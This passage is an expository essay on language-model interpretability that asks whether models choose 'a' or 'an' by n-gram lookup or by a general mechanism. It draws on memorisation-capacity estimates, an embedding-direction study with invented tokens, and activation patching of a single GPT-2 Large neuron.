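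If the transformer's predictions match one rule in one sentence and another rule in the next, something inside it must determine which earlier words matter. How it does this is still unexplained. It could use another table, or it could use the kind of general mechanism that lookup was supposed to make unnecessary.

In an unseen story from the same study, a character called Roxy "found an icy hill". Nguyen shows that after "found", the transformer and the best rule, which drew on 87 places in the training text, both predicted "a". After "an", the transformer predicted "unusual" and the rule predicted "old". We can learn little from the agreement on "a", because nothing before the article points to ice, so even a perfect forecaster would have preferred the more common article.

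### Longer sequences as training proceeds

Nguyen found that the resemblance to counts also changes during training. A transformer's predictions first grow closer to those of rules that use short contexts. Later they move away from rules that use up to four tokens of context, but keep getting closer to rules that use six or seven.

A larger study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, October 2025), shows that this also happens in other models, including two designs that are not transformers, Mamba and RWKV. The study examined 1,418 training snapshots of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. For tens of thousands of words in natural sentences, it compared the probability each snapshot gave the word with the word's n-gram probability in the training text, for n from 1 to 5. Early in training,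 the models' probabilities correlated best with word frequency, then with 2-grams, then with 3-grams, and so on. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

They also found that a word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it together explain up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' probabilities. The test sentences did not occur in the training text, so the models were not reproducing them from memory. But the shorter sequences within them often did, and an n-gram model uses those sequences.

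The 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence against the mechanism account than it appears. It reflects differences in probability across a whole vocabulary, from very common words to rare ones, which any competent predictor has to get roughly right. N-gram counts are also estimates of how English continues, and two good estimates of the same thing will correlate however they are produced. A model could fit this pattern almost perfectly and still differ from the counts in the few places where "apple" requires "an". But there is more direct evidence that transformers seem to contain parts of an n-gram table. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons in Meta's OPT models that respond to only a few particular n-grams, with more such neurons in the larger models. The dispute is over how much of the models' prediction comes from those parts.

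### A small model trained on Shakespeare

The most detailed defence of similarity lookup, in which the model compares the context with many stored ones, is a blog post, *Beyond Self-Attention* (Pather, 2024). Pather trained a character-level transformer with six layers, or blocks, and about 10 million parameters on 40,000 lines of Shakespeare. Pather's theory is that each block associates a prompt with a class of strings from the training text and predicts approximately whatever came after those strings.

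For example, he ran the prompt "And only l" through the model and recorded the output of the feed-forward part of the first block. He then ran all 858,923 distinct ten-character strings in the training text through the model and kept those with nearly the same output at that point. All 94 of the strings he kept, including "l gladly l", "our holy l" and "For many l", end in "y l". In the plays, the next character after these strings is most often "i", then "o", "a" and "e". The model's predicted probabilities for the prompt nearly match these frequencies, with a distance of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

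Usually one block was not enough, and Pather had to combine the results from all six. With all six combined, the average distance over 20,000 prompts was 0.17, which is a close fit. Unlike Nguyen, he did not have to pick a different kind of rule for every prompt. But he took the prompts from the training text, so the exact string was always among the stored ones. "And only l", for example, is on the list of 94. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on new text, which is where the lookup and mechanism accounts differ.

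Another difficulty is that the transformer itself supplies the measure of similarity. Its internal state puts "our holy l" close to "And only l" and does not depend on anything before the "y". Pather's program starts from that state and then consults the stored text. If the state already contained a forecast of the next noun, a program like Pather's would reproduce the preference for "an" without showing that the model works by lookup.

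The network also cannot be following this procedure literally, because the comparison needs six lists of 384 numbers for each of the 858,923 strings, or about 2 billion numbers, and the network has only 10 million parameters. At most, it contains some compressed equivalent. The same distinction between what a network outputs and how it works applies to n-gram models in general. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) cites earlier proofs that a transformer can represent any n-gram model. But it reports that transformers trained on text from n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities learned them less well than simple counting did. That would be odd if transformers naturally worked by table lookup, because such an n-gram model is just a table of probabilities.

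### How much a model can store

The most general argument against lookup is that a model's parameters have limited space. A table of everything in the training text would have to fit into them, and researchers have measured how much they can hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Writing down one sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The sequences have no pattern to learn, so if a trained model makes it possible to write one in fewer bits, the saving can come only from what the model has stored about that sequence. They added up the savings over all the sequences and increased the amount of data until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only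 from 3.51 to 3.83.

The other number in the calculation is the size of the training text. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all Qwen-3 models went through a first stage with over 30 trillion tokens, a second with about 5 trillion and a third with hundreds of billions. That agrees with the usual total of about 36 trillion. For the model with 14 billion parameters, the largest that Hanna and Ameisen tested on "a" and "an", the sum is

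14 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 50 billion bits

50 billion bits / 36 trillion tokens ≈ 0.0014 bits per token

Other estimates of capacity are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews a study that found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit when each appears 100 times. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimates between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter, and finds that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

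| Bits per parameter | Capacity at 14 billion parameters | Bits per training token |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 50 billion bits | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 28 billion bits | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 14 billion bits | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 7 billion bits | 0.0002 |

Nguyen's larger transformer, after learning all it could from Wikipedia, still needed about 3.3 bits to encode each token of an unseen article. At about 3 bits per token, the whole training text is about 2,000 times larger than the highest estimate of capacity. That estimate is extrapolated from models with at most 20 million parameters that learned random sequences, but even a capacity ten times higher would be too small to hold the table.

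Even a record of the articles alone could be too large for the model to store. If "an" makes up 14 per cent of indefinite articles, recording which one occurred takes 0.58 bits on average. If we assume that one training token in a hundred is an indefinite article, recording all of them in order takes about 210 billion bits, four times what the model can hold. A model can store much less if it can predict most of the articles from their contexts, but to do so it needs some regularity that covers many contexts.

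By the same arithmetic, the networks that seemed most like lookup tables have far more room relative to their training text. Pather's can hold about 36 million bits, enough to store its complete Shakespeare text five times, since that text takes fewer than 7 million bits at 6 bits per character. Nguyen's two models have room for a little more than 1 bit per training token, about 800 times as much as the Qwen-3 model. Results from these networks may therefore not carry over to large models, which have far more training text per parameter.

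A large model has room to memorise some passages word for word, but not all of its training text. Text that recurs hundreds of times is the obvious candidate. One common test for memorisation gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Morris and colleagues found that a model can pass this test without having stored the passage, because some text is easy to continue. They trained models on web text from which they had removed all duplicates, then prompted them with the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages. Models trained on very little text could complete every training passage. With more training text, the completion rate fell but stayed above zero, settling at almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never seen.

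Researchers disagree about whether language models memorise text before they learn general patterns. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, models memorised individual passages until they were full, and their predictions on new text began to improve only after that. They report a theory that a model without room for separate passages has to share information between them. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the reverse order in small transformers that learned an artificial language. The language had six groups of ten words, and its grammar fixed the order of the groups. From the start, the models gave rising probability to seen and unseen sentences alike, up to about the level that knowledge of the grammar alone would justify. Much later, the larger models began to favour the sentences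 they had seen and became worse at predicting the others. This is evidence against the storage of whole sentences early in training, but the models could still have stored word pairs, because nearly every permitted pair of neighbouring words probably occurred in the training sentences.

The storage argument rules out a table of all contexts, but it still allows a great deal of lookup. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any five-token phrase takes at most 83 bits to store, so 50 billion bits would be enough for 600 million such phrases. "Quite an achievement" and "half an hour" could easily be among them. The argument also doesn't rule out similarity lookup, which can work without a stored list of cases. Memorizing the articles that go with individual tokens would take very little storage. Kim and Lee's list for Llama-3.2-3B contains about 9,000 tokens that nearly always take the same article.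 Recording the right article for each of them, without any rule, takes one bit per token, or about 9,000 bits out of billions.

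## Is the right article stored word by word?

A model easily has room to store the right article for each word separately. This would let it write "an hour" and "a university" correctly, but it would have no basis for choosing the article before a new word. Alternatively, the model may have learned a property that many words share, such as an opening vowel sound, and use it in the same way for all of them. Kim and Lee looked for such a property in the embeddings of three small open models: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Google's Gemma-3-1b. They found one and showed that the models use it to choose the article. It is less clear whether the property is a sound or a remembered fact about each word.

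### A direction that separates "hour" from "house"

Kim and Lee first inferred which tokens start with a vowel sound from usage, not from a pronunciation dictionary. Using counts from up to 500,000 Wikipedia articles, they labelled tokens that appeared at least 30 times after "a" or "an", with at least 95 per cent of those occurrences after the same one. They labelled tokens that take "an" vowel-initial and those that take "a" consonant-initial. They acknowledge that these labels may be imperfect proxies for sound.

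They then gave every token a second label according to whether its first letter was a, e, i, o or u. For most tokens, such as "banana", "city" and "apple", the two labels agree. They used these ordinary tokens to train a linear classifier, which learns one weight for each number in an embedding and computes a score:

score = w · E + b

Here E is the token's embedding, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · E is the sum of the embedding's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. A positive score means "vowel-initial". Because w has as many numbers as an embedding, it defines a direction in the space of embeddings. Rescaling w to length 1 gives the vector d, and E · d is the token's coordinate along that direction. This coordinate is high for words like "apple" and low for words like "banana".

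A classifier trained only on ordinary tokens could have learned to recognise first letters, so Kim and Lee tested it on the exceptions, such as "hour", "honor", "one" and "university", where the first letter suggests the wrong article.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Accuracy on ordinary tokens left out of training | Exceptions correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,934 | 99.89% | 41 of 41 | none |
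| Qwen2.5-3B | 8,915 | 99.85% | 39 of 41 | "heir", "honors" |
| Gemma-3-1b | 9,873 | 99.93% | 49 of 50 | "hei" |

A classifier that went by the first letter would get every exception wrong, so spelling can't explain these scores. The direction also depends very little on which tokens were in the training set. Kim and Lee refitted it on 200 random resamples, and the new directions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.989 to the original, where 1 means identical.

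"Hei", Gemma's one error, is not a word. It presumably got its label as the first piece of words such as "heiress". A fragment like this has no pronunciation of its own, but text still shows which articles came before it.

### What remains without the direction

A classifier finds one direction that works, but others might work as well. To check, Kim and Lee removed d from every embedding by subtracting the part of the embedding that lies along it:

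E′ = E − (E · d) d

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, d is (0.6, 0.8), and a token's embedding is (2, 1). The embedding's coordinate along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose coordinate along d is zero. The part of the embedding perpendicular to d doesn't change. Kim and Lee then trained a new linear classifier and a small neural network on what was left of the embeddings. The neural network can detect patterns that no single direction captures.

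| Model | New linear classifier, ordinary tokens | Chance level | Neural network on exceptions, before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8% | 61.2% | 100% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.3% | 59.4% | 98.3% | 54.2% |
| Gemma-3-1b | 51.7% | 56.9% | 100% | 48.6% |

Consonant-initial tokens outnumber vowel-initial ones by about four to one, so chance accuracy for the linear classifier is not 50 per cent. Kim and Lee estimated it by shuffling the labels 200 times and training a classifier on each shuffled set. For the neural network, they averaged the accuracy on the two kinds of exception, which makes chance 50 per cent.

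The linear classifier does worse than chance, probably because Kim and Lee fitted d to all the ordinary tokens, including those on which they later tested the new classifier. After the removal, the two groups of tokens hardly differ overall. If four-fifths of the tokens still show a slight difference, the remaining fifth must show the opposite difference, so a classifier that learns from the four-fifths goes wrong on the rest. The first column may therefore understate how much information is left. Kim and Lee did not use the exceptions to fit d, so the exceptions give a fairer check, although there are only 41 to 50 of them. On that check, too, almost no useful information remains.

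### How tokens come to carry spelling

This collapse is a little surprising, because earlier work found that embeddings contain a good deal of information about spelling, and the first letter would be enough to tell "apple" from "banana". Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small program to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. With embeddings from GPT-2 Medium, it correctly spelled 32.9 per cent of the tokens it had not seen in training. This fell to 17.9 per cent when they removed similar tokens from its training set, so that it could not spell "dogs" by having seen "dog". It never spelled a token correctly when given random vectors instead of embeddings.

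Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, proposed two ways a model could learn letters it never sees. The first is through grammar. About 12 per cent of American English words contain a "y", but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so a model that recognises a word as an adverb can infer that it probably contains a "y". The second is through differences in how tokenizers split the same word. The GPT models' tokenizer usually treats "dictionary" as one token when a space comes before it, but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" when there is no space, and splits the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". Knowing the letters would help a model recognise all of these as the same word.

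Their best-known figure, a score of 93.7 out of 100 for detecting whether a GPT-J token contains a given letter, is too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that it applies only to the letter "z", and that accuracy over the whole alphabet is 84 to 88 per cent, with chance at 50. They also trained small models on altered text to see where the information comes from. In one experiment they cut every word into pieces of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". A classifier that used a piece's embedding to judge whether it contained a given letter was right 80.3 per cent of the time for pieces inside a word, but only 50.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance, for pieces at the beginning. English allows only some letter sequences within a word, so each piece limits what can come next, but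 the end of one word does little to limit the letters of the following one.

The indefinite article is an exception, because "an" reveals something about the first sound of the next word. It is therefore an unusually direct source of information about tokens that begin a word, and much of a model's knowledge of their first sounds may come from it. Ordinary tokenizers provide other clues. With one such tokenizer, Sato and Sasano measured 75.3 per cent for short tokens at the beginning of a word. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) also reports that models reconstruct much of the information about letters in later layers, rather than simply keeping it in the embedding layer. In Kim and Lee's models, either the first letter is hard to extract from the embedding with a small network, or most of the information about it lies along d.

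### Sound or a record of articles

The test on exceptions separates sound from spelling, but not from the article a word usually follows, since "hour" follows "an" in the training text. Training could still have adjusted the coordinate separately for each token, according to the articles that came before it. Every token in the test had followed an article at least 30 times in a sample of Wikipedia alone, so the models had probably seen each one in that position many times.

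The way a model learns makes it easy to see how such a record could arise. After "an", the model has to raise the probability of every token that can follow it and lower the probability of the others. Since the unembedding scores each token by how well it matches the final internal state, a component of size β along d in the state after "an" adds

β × (E · d)

to the logit of each token, leaving aside a final rescaling step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 20, the coordinate of "hour" is 0.2 and the coordinate of "house" is −0.2. The logit of "hour" then rises by 4 and that of "house" falls by 4. The difference of 8 makes "hour" about 3,000 times more likely relative to "house" than it was before. After "a", β would be negative and the effect would be reversed. One number per token is thus enough for the model to choose a word that agrees with an article already in the text, and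 each occurrence of "an hour" in training pushes the number for "hour" in the right direction.

All three models use the same table for the embedding and the unembedding, so the same numbers help to predict "hour" and represent it as input. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that shared tables resemble the output tables of comparable models more than their input tables. They trace this to early training, when the adjustments that improve output are larger. This makes it more plausible that the coordinate began as an aid to predicting the word after an article. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), a theoretical paper, also argues that gradient descent by itself tends to arrange such properties along straight directions. If so, it is not very surprising to find the property concentrated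 in one direction, whether it is a sound or a statistic.

There is separate evidence that embeddings do contain information about sound. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) studied Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller relative of one of Kim and Lee's models, using labels from a pronunciation dictionary. A linear classifier identified the right set of sounds for about 96 per cent of single-token words, compared with 42 per cent for random embeddings. They also shifted the embedding of "leet" from the direction for its own vowel towards the direction for the vowel in "bet", and had the model list rhymes. As they increased the shift, the model tended to switch to words with the new vowel.

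This shows that the embedding contains some information about pronunciation and that the model can use it, but not that d is part of that information. The classifier detects which sounds occur in a word but not where, so it should give the same result for "eat" and "tea", which have the same two sounds in opposite orders. The two words need different articles when they are used as modifiers or quoted as words, and the information found in the rhyme experiment isn't enough to choose the right one.

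### The nonce test

Even if each token's coordinate is a stored number, the model might use it in a general way. Kim and Lee tested this with invented tokens. They took the idea from the psychologist Jean Berko, who found in 1958 that children could form the plural of made-up words such as "wug", although they could not have heard "wugs" before.

Instead of inventing a spelling, Kim and Lee invented embeddings. They calculated the average of the ordinary trigger tokens' embeddings and how the numbers in them vary together, and then drew 500 random vectors from a normal distribution with the same average and variation. They removed the component along d from each vector z and added a chosen amount α back:

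z(α) = z − (z · d) d + α d

They made 30 versions of each invented token that differed only in their position along d, α. The values of α ran from −0.5 to 1.5, where 0 is the average coordinate of consonant-initial tokens and 1 is the average for vowel-initial ones.

Kim and Lee then put each vector into the embedding table in place of an unused token and asked the model to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a" followed by the invented token. The Chinese words for "a" are the same whatever sound comes next, so they do not indicate which English article to use. They started the English translation with "I saw" and recorded the probabilities of "a" and "an" as the next token.

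At the consonant end of the scale, all three models strongly preferred "a", which was the top-1 prediction for almost all of the 500 tokens. As α increased, the preference moved towards "an", which became the top-1 prediction for most tokens at the vowel end. The preference for "an" at the vowel end was weaker than the preference for "a" at the consonant end. Kim and Lee suggest that this is because "a" is much more frequent overall.

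In Llama, the invented tokens lay about as far from the average embedding as real trigger tokens did (1.114 against 1.111), but their cosine similarity to the nearest real token averaged only 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real ones. The model therefore could not have taken the article from one close neighbour, though it may have used other kinds of analogy with stored words.

The test shows that the models must have some process, common to many tokens, that turns the coordinate along d into a preference for "a" or "an". Separate links from each known word to its article could not alone explain the result.

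Kim and Lee set the nonce token's coordinate themselves, so their test does not show where a real new word's coordinate would come from, or whether the model could work it out. In Berko's test, children heard how "wug" ends and had to work out the plural from the sound. If d represents sound, the nonce test is a fair equivalent of Berko's. If d records which article a token takes, Kim and Lee in effect gave the model the answer, and found that it can read an answer stored in that form for any token.

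The model did not have to anticipate a word in the nonce test, because the Chinese sentence already contained the invented token. Kim and Lee studied anticipation in separate forecasting and steering experiments.

### Korean, Turkish, Italian and French

Many languages have small words or endings whose form depends on a neighbouring sound. Kim and Lee repeated the nonce test on four of them, each with a model suited to the language. Each time, they again took labels from Wikipedia usage, fitted a direction, and varied the coordinate of invented tokens along it.

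| Language | Model | Forms | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | EXAONE-4.0-1.2B | object particle "-eul" or "-reul" | Whether the noun before it ends in a consonant |
| Turkish | Trendyol-LLM-8B-T1 | "-de"/"-te" or "-da"/"-ta", meaning "in" or "at" | Whether the vowel before it is a front or a back vowel |
| Italian | Minerva-7B | "un" or "uno", meaning "a" | The opening sounds of the next word |
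| French | Lucie-7B | "le"/"la" or "l'", meaning "the" | Whether the next word begins with a vowel sound |

In Korean, for example, "chaek" ("book") takes "-eul", while "sagwa" ("apple") takes "-reul". The models started with different preferences, but moving the coordinate clearly shifted the top-1 prediction towards the expected form in all four languages. A shared coordinate is therefore not specific to English or to three particular models. It also works when the deciding sound comes before the ending, as in Korean and Turkish, so the model doesn't have to anticipate that sound.

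The Italian model Minerva-7B bears on how the coordinate arises because it has separate tables for input and output. If training had put the coordinate only into the output table, it could not affect the model when it reads an invented token. A coordinate that works on the input side must therefore have some use there. The model could still learn that use from articles, because a word that has already appeared in a text often appears again with "un" or "uno" in front of it.

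The French result is harder to interpret because Kim and Lee compared tokens that begin with a space to tokens that do not. Nouns after "le" and "la" follow a space, whereas nouns after "l'" directly follow the apostrophe. The direction may partly reflect this difference. If an invented token looks like one that should have no leading space, it fits better after "l'", regardless of its sound. In English, Kim and Lee avoided the problem by counting only tokens that begin with a space.

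In all four languages, as in English, the labels came from the forms that occur in text. The results therefore make it more likely that models commonly use a shared coordinate, but they don't help decide whether the coordinate represents a sound.

### Questions about the sound

If d represented the opening sound of a word, changing it might also change the model's answers to questions about that sound. Kim and Lee used the same 500 invented tokens and the same 30 values, but replaced the translation with a yes-or-no question. They put the invented token after "the" and asked whether the noun begins with a consonant sound in English pronunciation or, in a second version, a vowel sound.

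The coordinate had a much weaker and less consistent effect on these answers than on the article. The answers did not move steadily from "no" to "yes" as the coordinate moved towards the side in question. Kim and Lee conclude that the information a model uses to choose the article is not reliably available when it answers questions about pronunciation. People use the same knowledge of how the word sounds for both tasks.

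The failure is to be expected if d records article use. Someone who had only memorised which words take "an" couldn't use that list to describe the sound of a new word either. But the failure could have other explanations. The models are small, and it would help to know how well they answer the same question about "apple" and "banana". If they often get real words wrong, their answers about invented ones mean little.

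The invented tokens may also be poorly suited to this question. McLaughlin and colleagues found directions for individual sounds, and a sampled vector has roughly random values along them, which need not agree with its value along d. If the model used those directions to describe the pronunciation, it would have muddled information, and changing the value along d would do little to correct it. The experiment would then show that the model has two kinds of information about sound and uses each for a different purpose.

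A model can also answer wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal states of several models to detect whether two words rhyme, how many syllables a word has and which sounds it contains. The information was far from perfect and was generally clearest in the middle layers. Liao and Shi warn that tests that ask models directly may underestimate this knowledge.

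### Experiments that would separate sound from article use

Researchers could also test this without invented words, using tokens such as "asks", "owns" and "hours". These hardly ever come right after "a" or "an", so a record of article use would contain little about them. Kim and Lee's minimum of 30 occurrences excluded most such tokens. A researcher could compute their coordinates along d and compare them with a pronunciation dictionary. If "asks" and "owns" lie clearly on the vowel side, the coordinate depends on more than the articles that came before each word. "Hours" would be weaker evidence, since its embedding could resemble that of "hour". Qwen's error on "honors" is suggestive, because that word is usually a plural or a verb and follows "an" mainly in phrases like "an honors degree", but a single error is weak evidence.

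Words whose usual article does not match their sound would also be useful. Many writers put "an" before "historic" although they pronounce the "h". If the coordinate follows sound, "historic" should fall firmly among the words that start with a consonant sound, but if it follows usage, "historic" should fall somewhere in between. Kim and Lee probably excluded most such words by requiring 95 per cent of a word's occurrences to have the same article.

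The most informative test would use new words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, because the model would have to work out the opening sound itself. Suppose two invented animal names, "unifex" and "unneb", both begin with the token "un". Most English speakers would probably say "a unifex", as in "a uniform", but "an unneb". A text could introduce each animal with "the", which doesn't give away the answer, and continue with "Yesterday I saw". A model that relies on a stored value for "un" would choose the same article for both. A model that chose correctly would have to combine the tokens into something like a pronunciation, or at least compare the whole word with similar ones.

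A failure on this test would be harder to interpret than a success, because splitting a word into tokens can obscure its sound. Liao and Shi found that sound information is poorer when token boundaries do not match syllable boundaries. When they put slashes between the letters of words, so that the model received each letter separately, the best accuracy of their rhyme classifier for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 79.8 to 85.1 per cent. An experimenter could present the invented animals with and without slashes, or state the pronunciation outright, for example by introducing a "hobrel" with a silent "h". If the model then wrote "an hobrel", it would have used information that could not have been stored with the word's first token. The experimenter could also measure and change the coordinate along d at the end of the invented word, to see whether the model had passed that information through the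 same direction that it uses for "hour".

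## Which part of the network raises the probability of "an"?

In 2023, three years before Kim and Lee's work on the words that follow the article, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo started from the article itself and looked for the part of a model that raises the score of "an". Their project, which grew out of a 48-hour hackathon, was the first to trace this choice inside a language model. They used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, so the details may well differ in current models. They found that a single neuron accounts for about half of the model's shift toward "an" when the prompt mentions an apple tree instead of a lemon tree.

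### An apple tree and a lemon tree

Miller and Neo had trouble finding any prompt for which GPT-2 Small's top prediction was "an", so they switched to GPT-2 Large and eventually found one. The prompt was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. Without the first sentence, the model preferred continuations such as "picked up". When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the top prediction changed to "a".

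The model can't have been just repeating the earlier phrase, because it would then have favored "a" after "picked" in both versions. But this prompt is a weaker test of anticipation than Hanna and Ameisen's sentence about financial records, which does not contain the word "accountant". This prompt already contains "apple", so a direct association between "apple tree" and "an" would be enough to produce the result.

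### Reading the scores between layers

A model normally applies its unembedding only to the final state. The logit lens applies it to the state after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. For the state r after a given layer, the preference for "an" is

D = (u(an) − u(a)) · N(r)

Here u(an) and u(a) are the unembedding's lists of numbers for the two tokens, and N is the normalisation that rescales the state before the unembedding. If D is positive, "an" scores higher than "a". The lens often gives sensible results because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so intermediate states tend to have roughly the same format as the final one. Its results are still provisional. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the lens shows "enormous" as a candidate in GPT-2, but also "massive", which can't follow "an".

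GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. On the apple prompt, D moved towards "a" for most of the network and then jumped towards "an" at the MLP of layer 31. Miller and Neo guess that the earlier layers mostly determine that an indefinite article should come next, which favours "a" because it is more common.

However, the logit lens can miss information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, its output can be hard to interpret, because a model may represent the same feature differently in different layers. So if the lens shows a preference for "a" at layer 20, the state may still contain information favouring "an" in a form that the unembedding does not pick up.

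### Copying activations from one run to another

The lens also can't show what caused the jump, so Miller and Neo turned to activation patching. They ran the apple prompt (the clean run) and saved the output of every layer. Then they ran the lemon prompt (the corrupted run), replaced one layer's output with the saved one, and let the rest of the network continue from there. They did this for each layer in turn and computed

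recovery = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

where each difference is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is 1 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and that patching raises it from −3 to −1. The recovery is then 2/4, or 50 per cent. The patched model still prefers "a", so a recovery of 50 per cent does not necessarily change the choice.

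Layer 26 stood out among the attention layers. Miller and Neo think it brings information about "apple" to the position of "picked". Layers 0 and 31 stood out among the MLPs. The layer 0 MLP seems to act as an extension of GPT-2's embedding and matters for almost any prediction, so Miller and Neo concentrated on layer 31. Patching that whole MLP recovered 49 per cent of the difference.

Neurons in the same MLP do not affect one another, so they can be patched one at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50 per cent. The other neurons in the layer therefore contributed nothing on balance, and may have pushed the prediction slightly towards "a".

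Patching recovers only half of the difference, which is a little puzzling because the lens makes layer 31 look responsible for nearly all of it. Miller and Neo were not sure why, but suggested that a later MLP, in layer 33, might add to the score of "a" in the lemon run whether or not layer 31 has been patched. The two methods also measure different things, since the lens shows how the scores change from layer to layer within one run, while patching shows how much of the difference between two runs passes through a component.

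### What the 50 per cent means

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, not whether the model needs them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the two together raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted run uses random words, copying in the neuron's clean output restores "Prize", but copying in the head's clean output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Patching only in this direction would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

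The same applies to neuron 892. Its value in the apple run already reflects everything that earlier layers computed from the word "apple", so the 50 per cent includes their effect. Testing whether the neuron is necessary would require patching in the other direction, from the lemon run into the apple run, or ablating it. Even that test could understate the neuron's importance, because other components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

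Patching also detects only the components whose values differ between the two prompts. Both the apple and the lemon prompt call for an indefinite article, so patching misses the part of the network that establishes this, which has much the same values in both runs. Measuring the difference between the two logits also cancels out anything that raises "a" and "an" equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, that changing the measure from logit difference to probability can change which positions in the text look important. The 50 per cent is therefore a share of the choice between "a" and "an" after an article has become likely, not a share of the 64 per cent probability.

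One reader asked Miller and Neo whether they had picked this task from many similar ones, since anyone who tries enough tasks will eventually find a striking neuron. They replied that it was the first thing they had investigated. They had chosen the prompts so that changing one word would switch the top prediction, following an earlier study of how GPT-2 handles names. They agreed that patching could show only that the neuron mattered for this particular prompt, and said they had therefore also examined its weights and its behaviour on a large body of text.

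That resolves the concern about the choice of task, but the researchers had still searched for a prompt on which GPT-2 strongly predicted "an". A neuron that promotes "an" is likely to be unusually active on such a prompt, so its typical share may be below 50 per cent.

### What neuron 892 does

For a neuron in GPT-2, the strength of the response and the resulting addition to the residual stream are:

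activation = g(w_in · x + b)

contribution = activation × w_out

Here x is the normalised state, w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights, and b is a constant. The function g keeps the activation near zero unless its input is high enough. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the neuron's direct effect on the logit of "an" is its activation times w_out · u(an). Miller and Neo call w_out · u(an) the neuron's congruence with "an". It was far higher for neuron 892 than for any other neuron in the model. Neuron 892 was also congruent with variants such as "An" and "an" without a leading space. In effect, the neuron adds the embedding of "an" to the state, and the unembedding turns this into a higher score for "an".

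To see whether the neuron mattered beyond the fruit-tree example, they ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. They grouped the positions by the neuron's activation and measured how often "an" was the top prediction in each group. The proportion rose with the activation until "an" was always the top prediction. The trend was noisy. They suggested that several other neurons, which are also fairly congruent with "an", may raise its probability when neuron 892 is inactive, and that the probabilities of other tokens may rise at the same time as that of "an".

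"An" occurred 12,000 times in this text, but the model ranked it as the most likely next token only 1,500 times. Miller and Neo inferred from this that GPT-2 Large systematically underpredicts "an". The count alone doesn't show this, because top-1 counts understate how much probability a model gives to the rarer article. A better check would add up the probability of "an" at every position. A total much lower than 12,000 would show that the model underpredicts it.

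When asked what feeds the neuron, they said that its input weights also match the embedding of "an", though less closely than its output weights do. The neuron therefore responds partly to a state that already favours "an", and raises the probability of "an" further. They concluded that it is at least partly a signal booster.

It may seem odd that a booster could reverse the preference for "a" that the lens found in earlier layers. But the neuron can respond to the evidence for "an" even while "a" is ahead. With invented scores, and ignoring later layers, it could work like this:

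| Prompt | "an" before layer 31 | "a" before layer 31 | Neuron adds to "an" | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple tree | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Lemon tree | 3 | 6 | 0 | −3 |

In the apple run, "an" overtakes "a" at layer 31, as it appeared to do under the lens. Copying the neuron's activation into the lemon run raises the score of "an" minus that of "a" from −3 to −1, a 50 per cent recovery. But the score of "an" was already 2 points higher for the apple tree than for the lemon tree before the neuron contributed. Some earlier part of the network had distinguished apples from lemons in a way that affected the article, and the neuron increased that difference.

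### Other neurons that promote particular tokens

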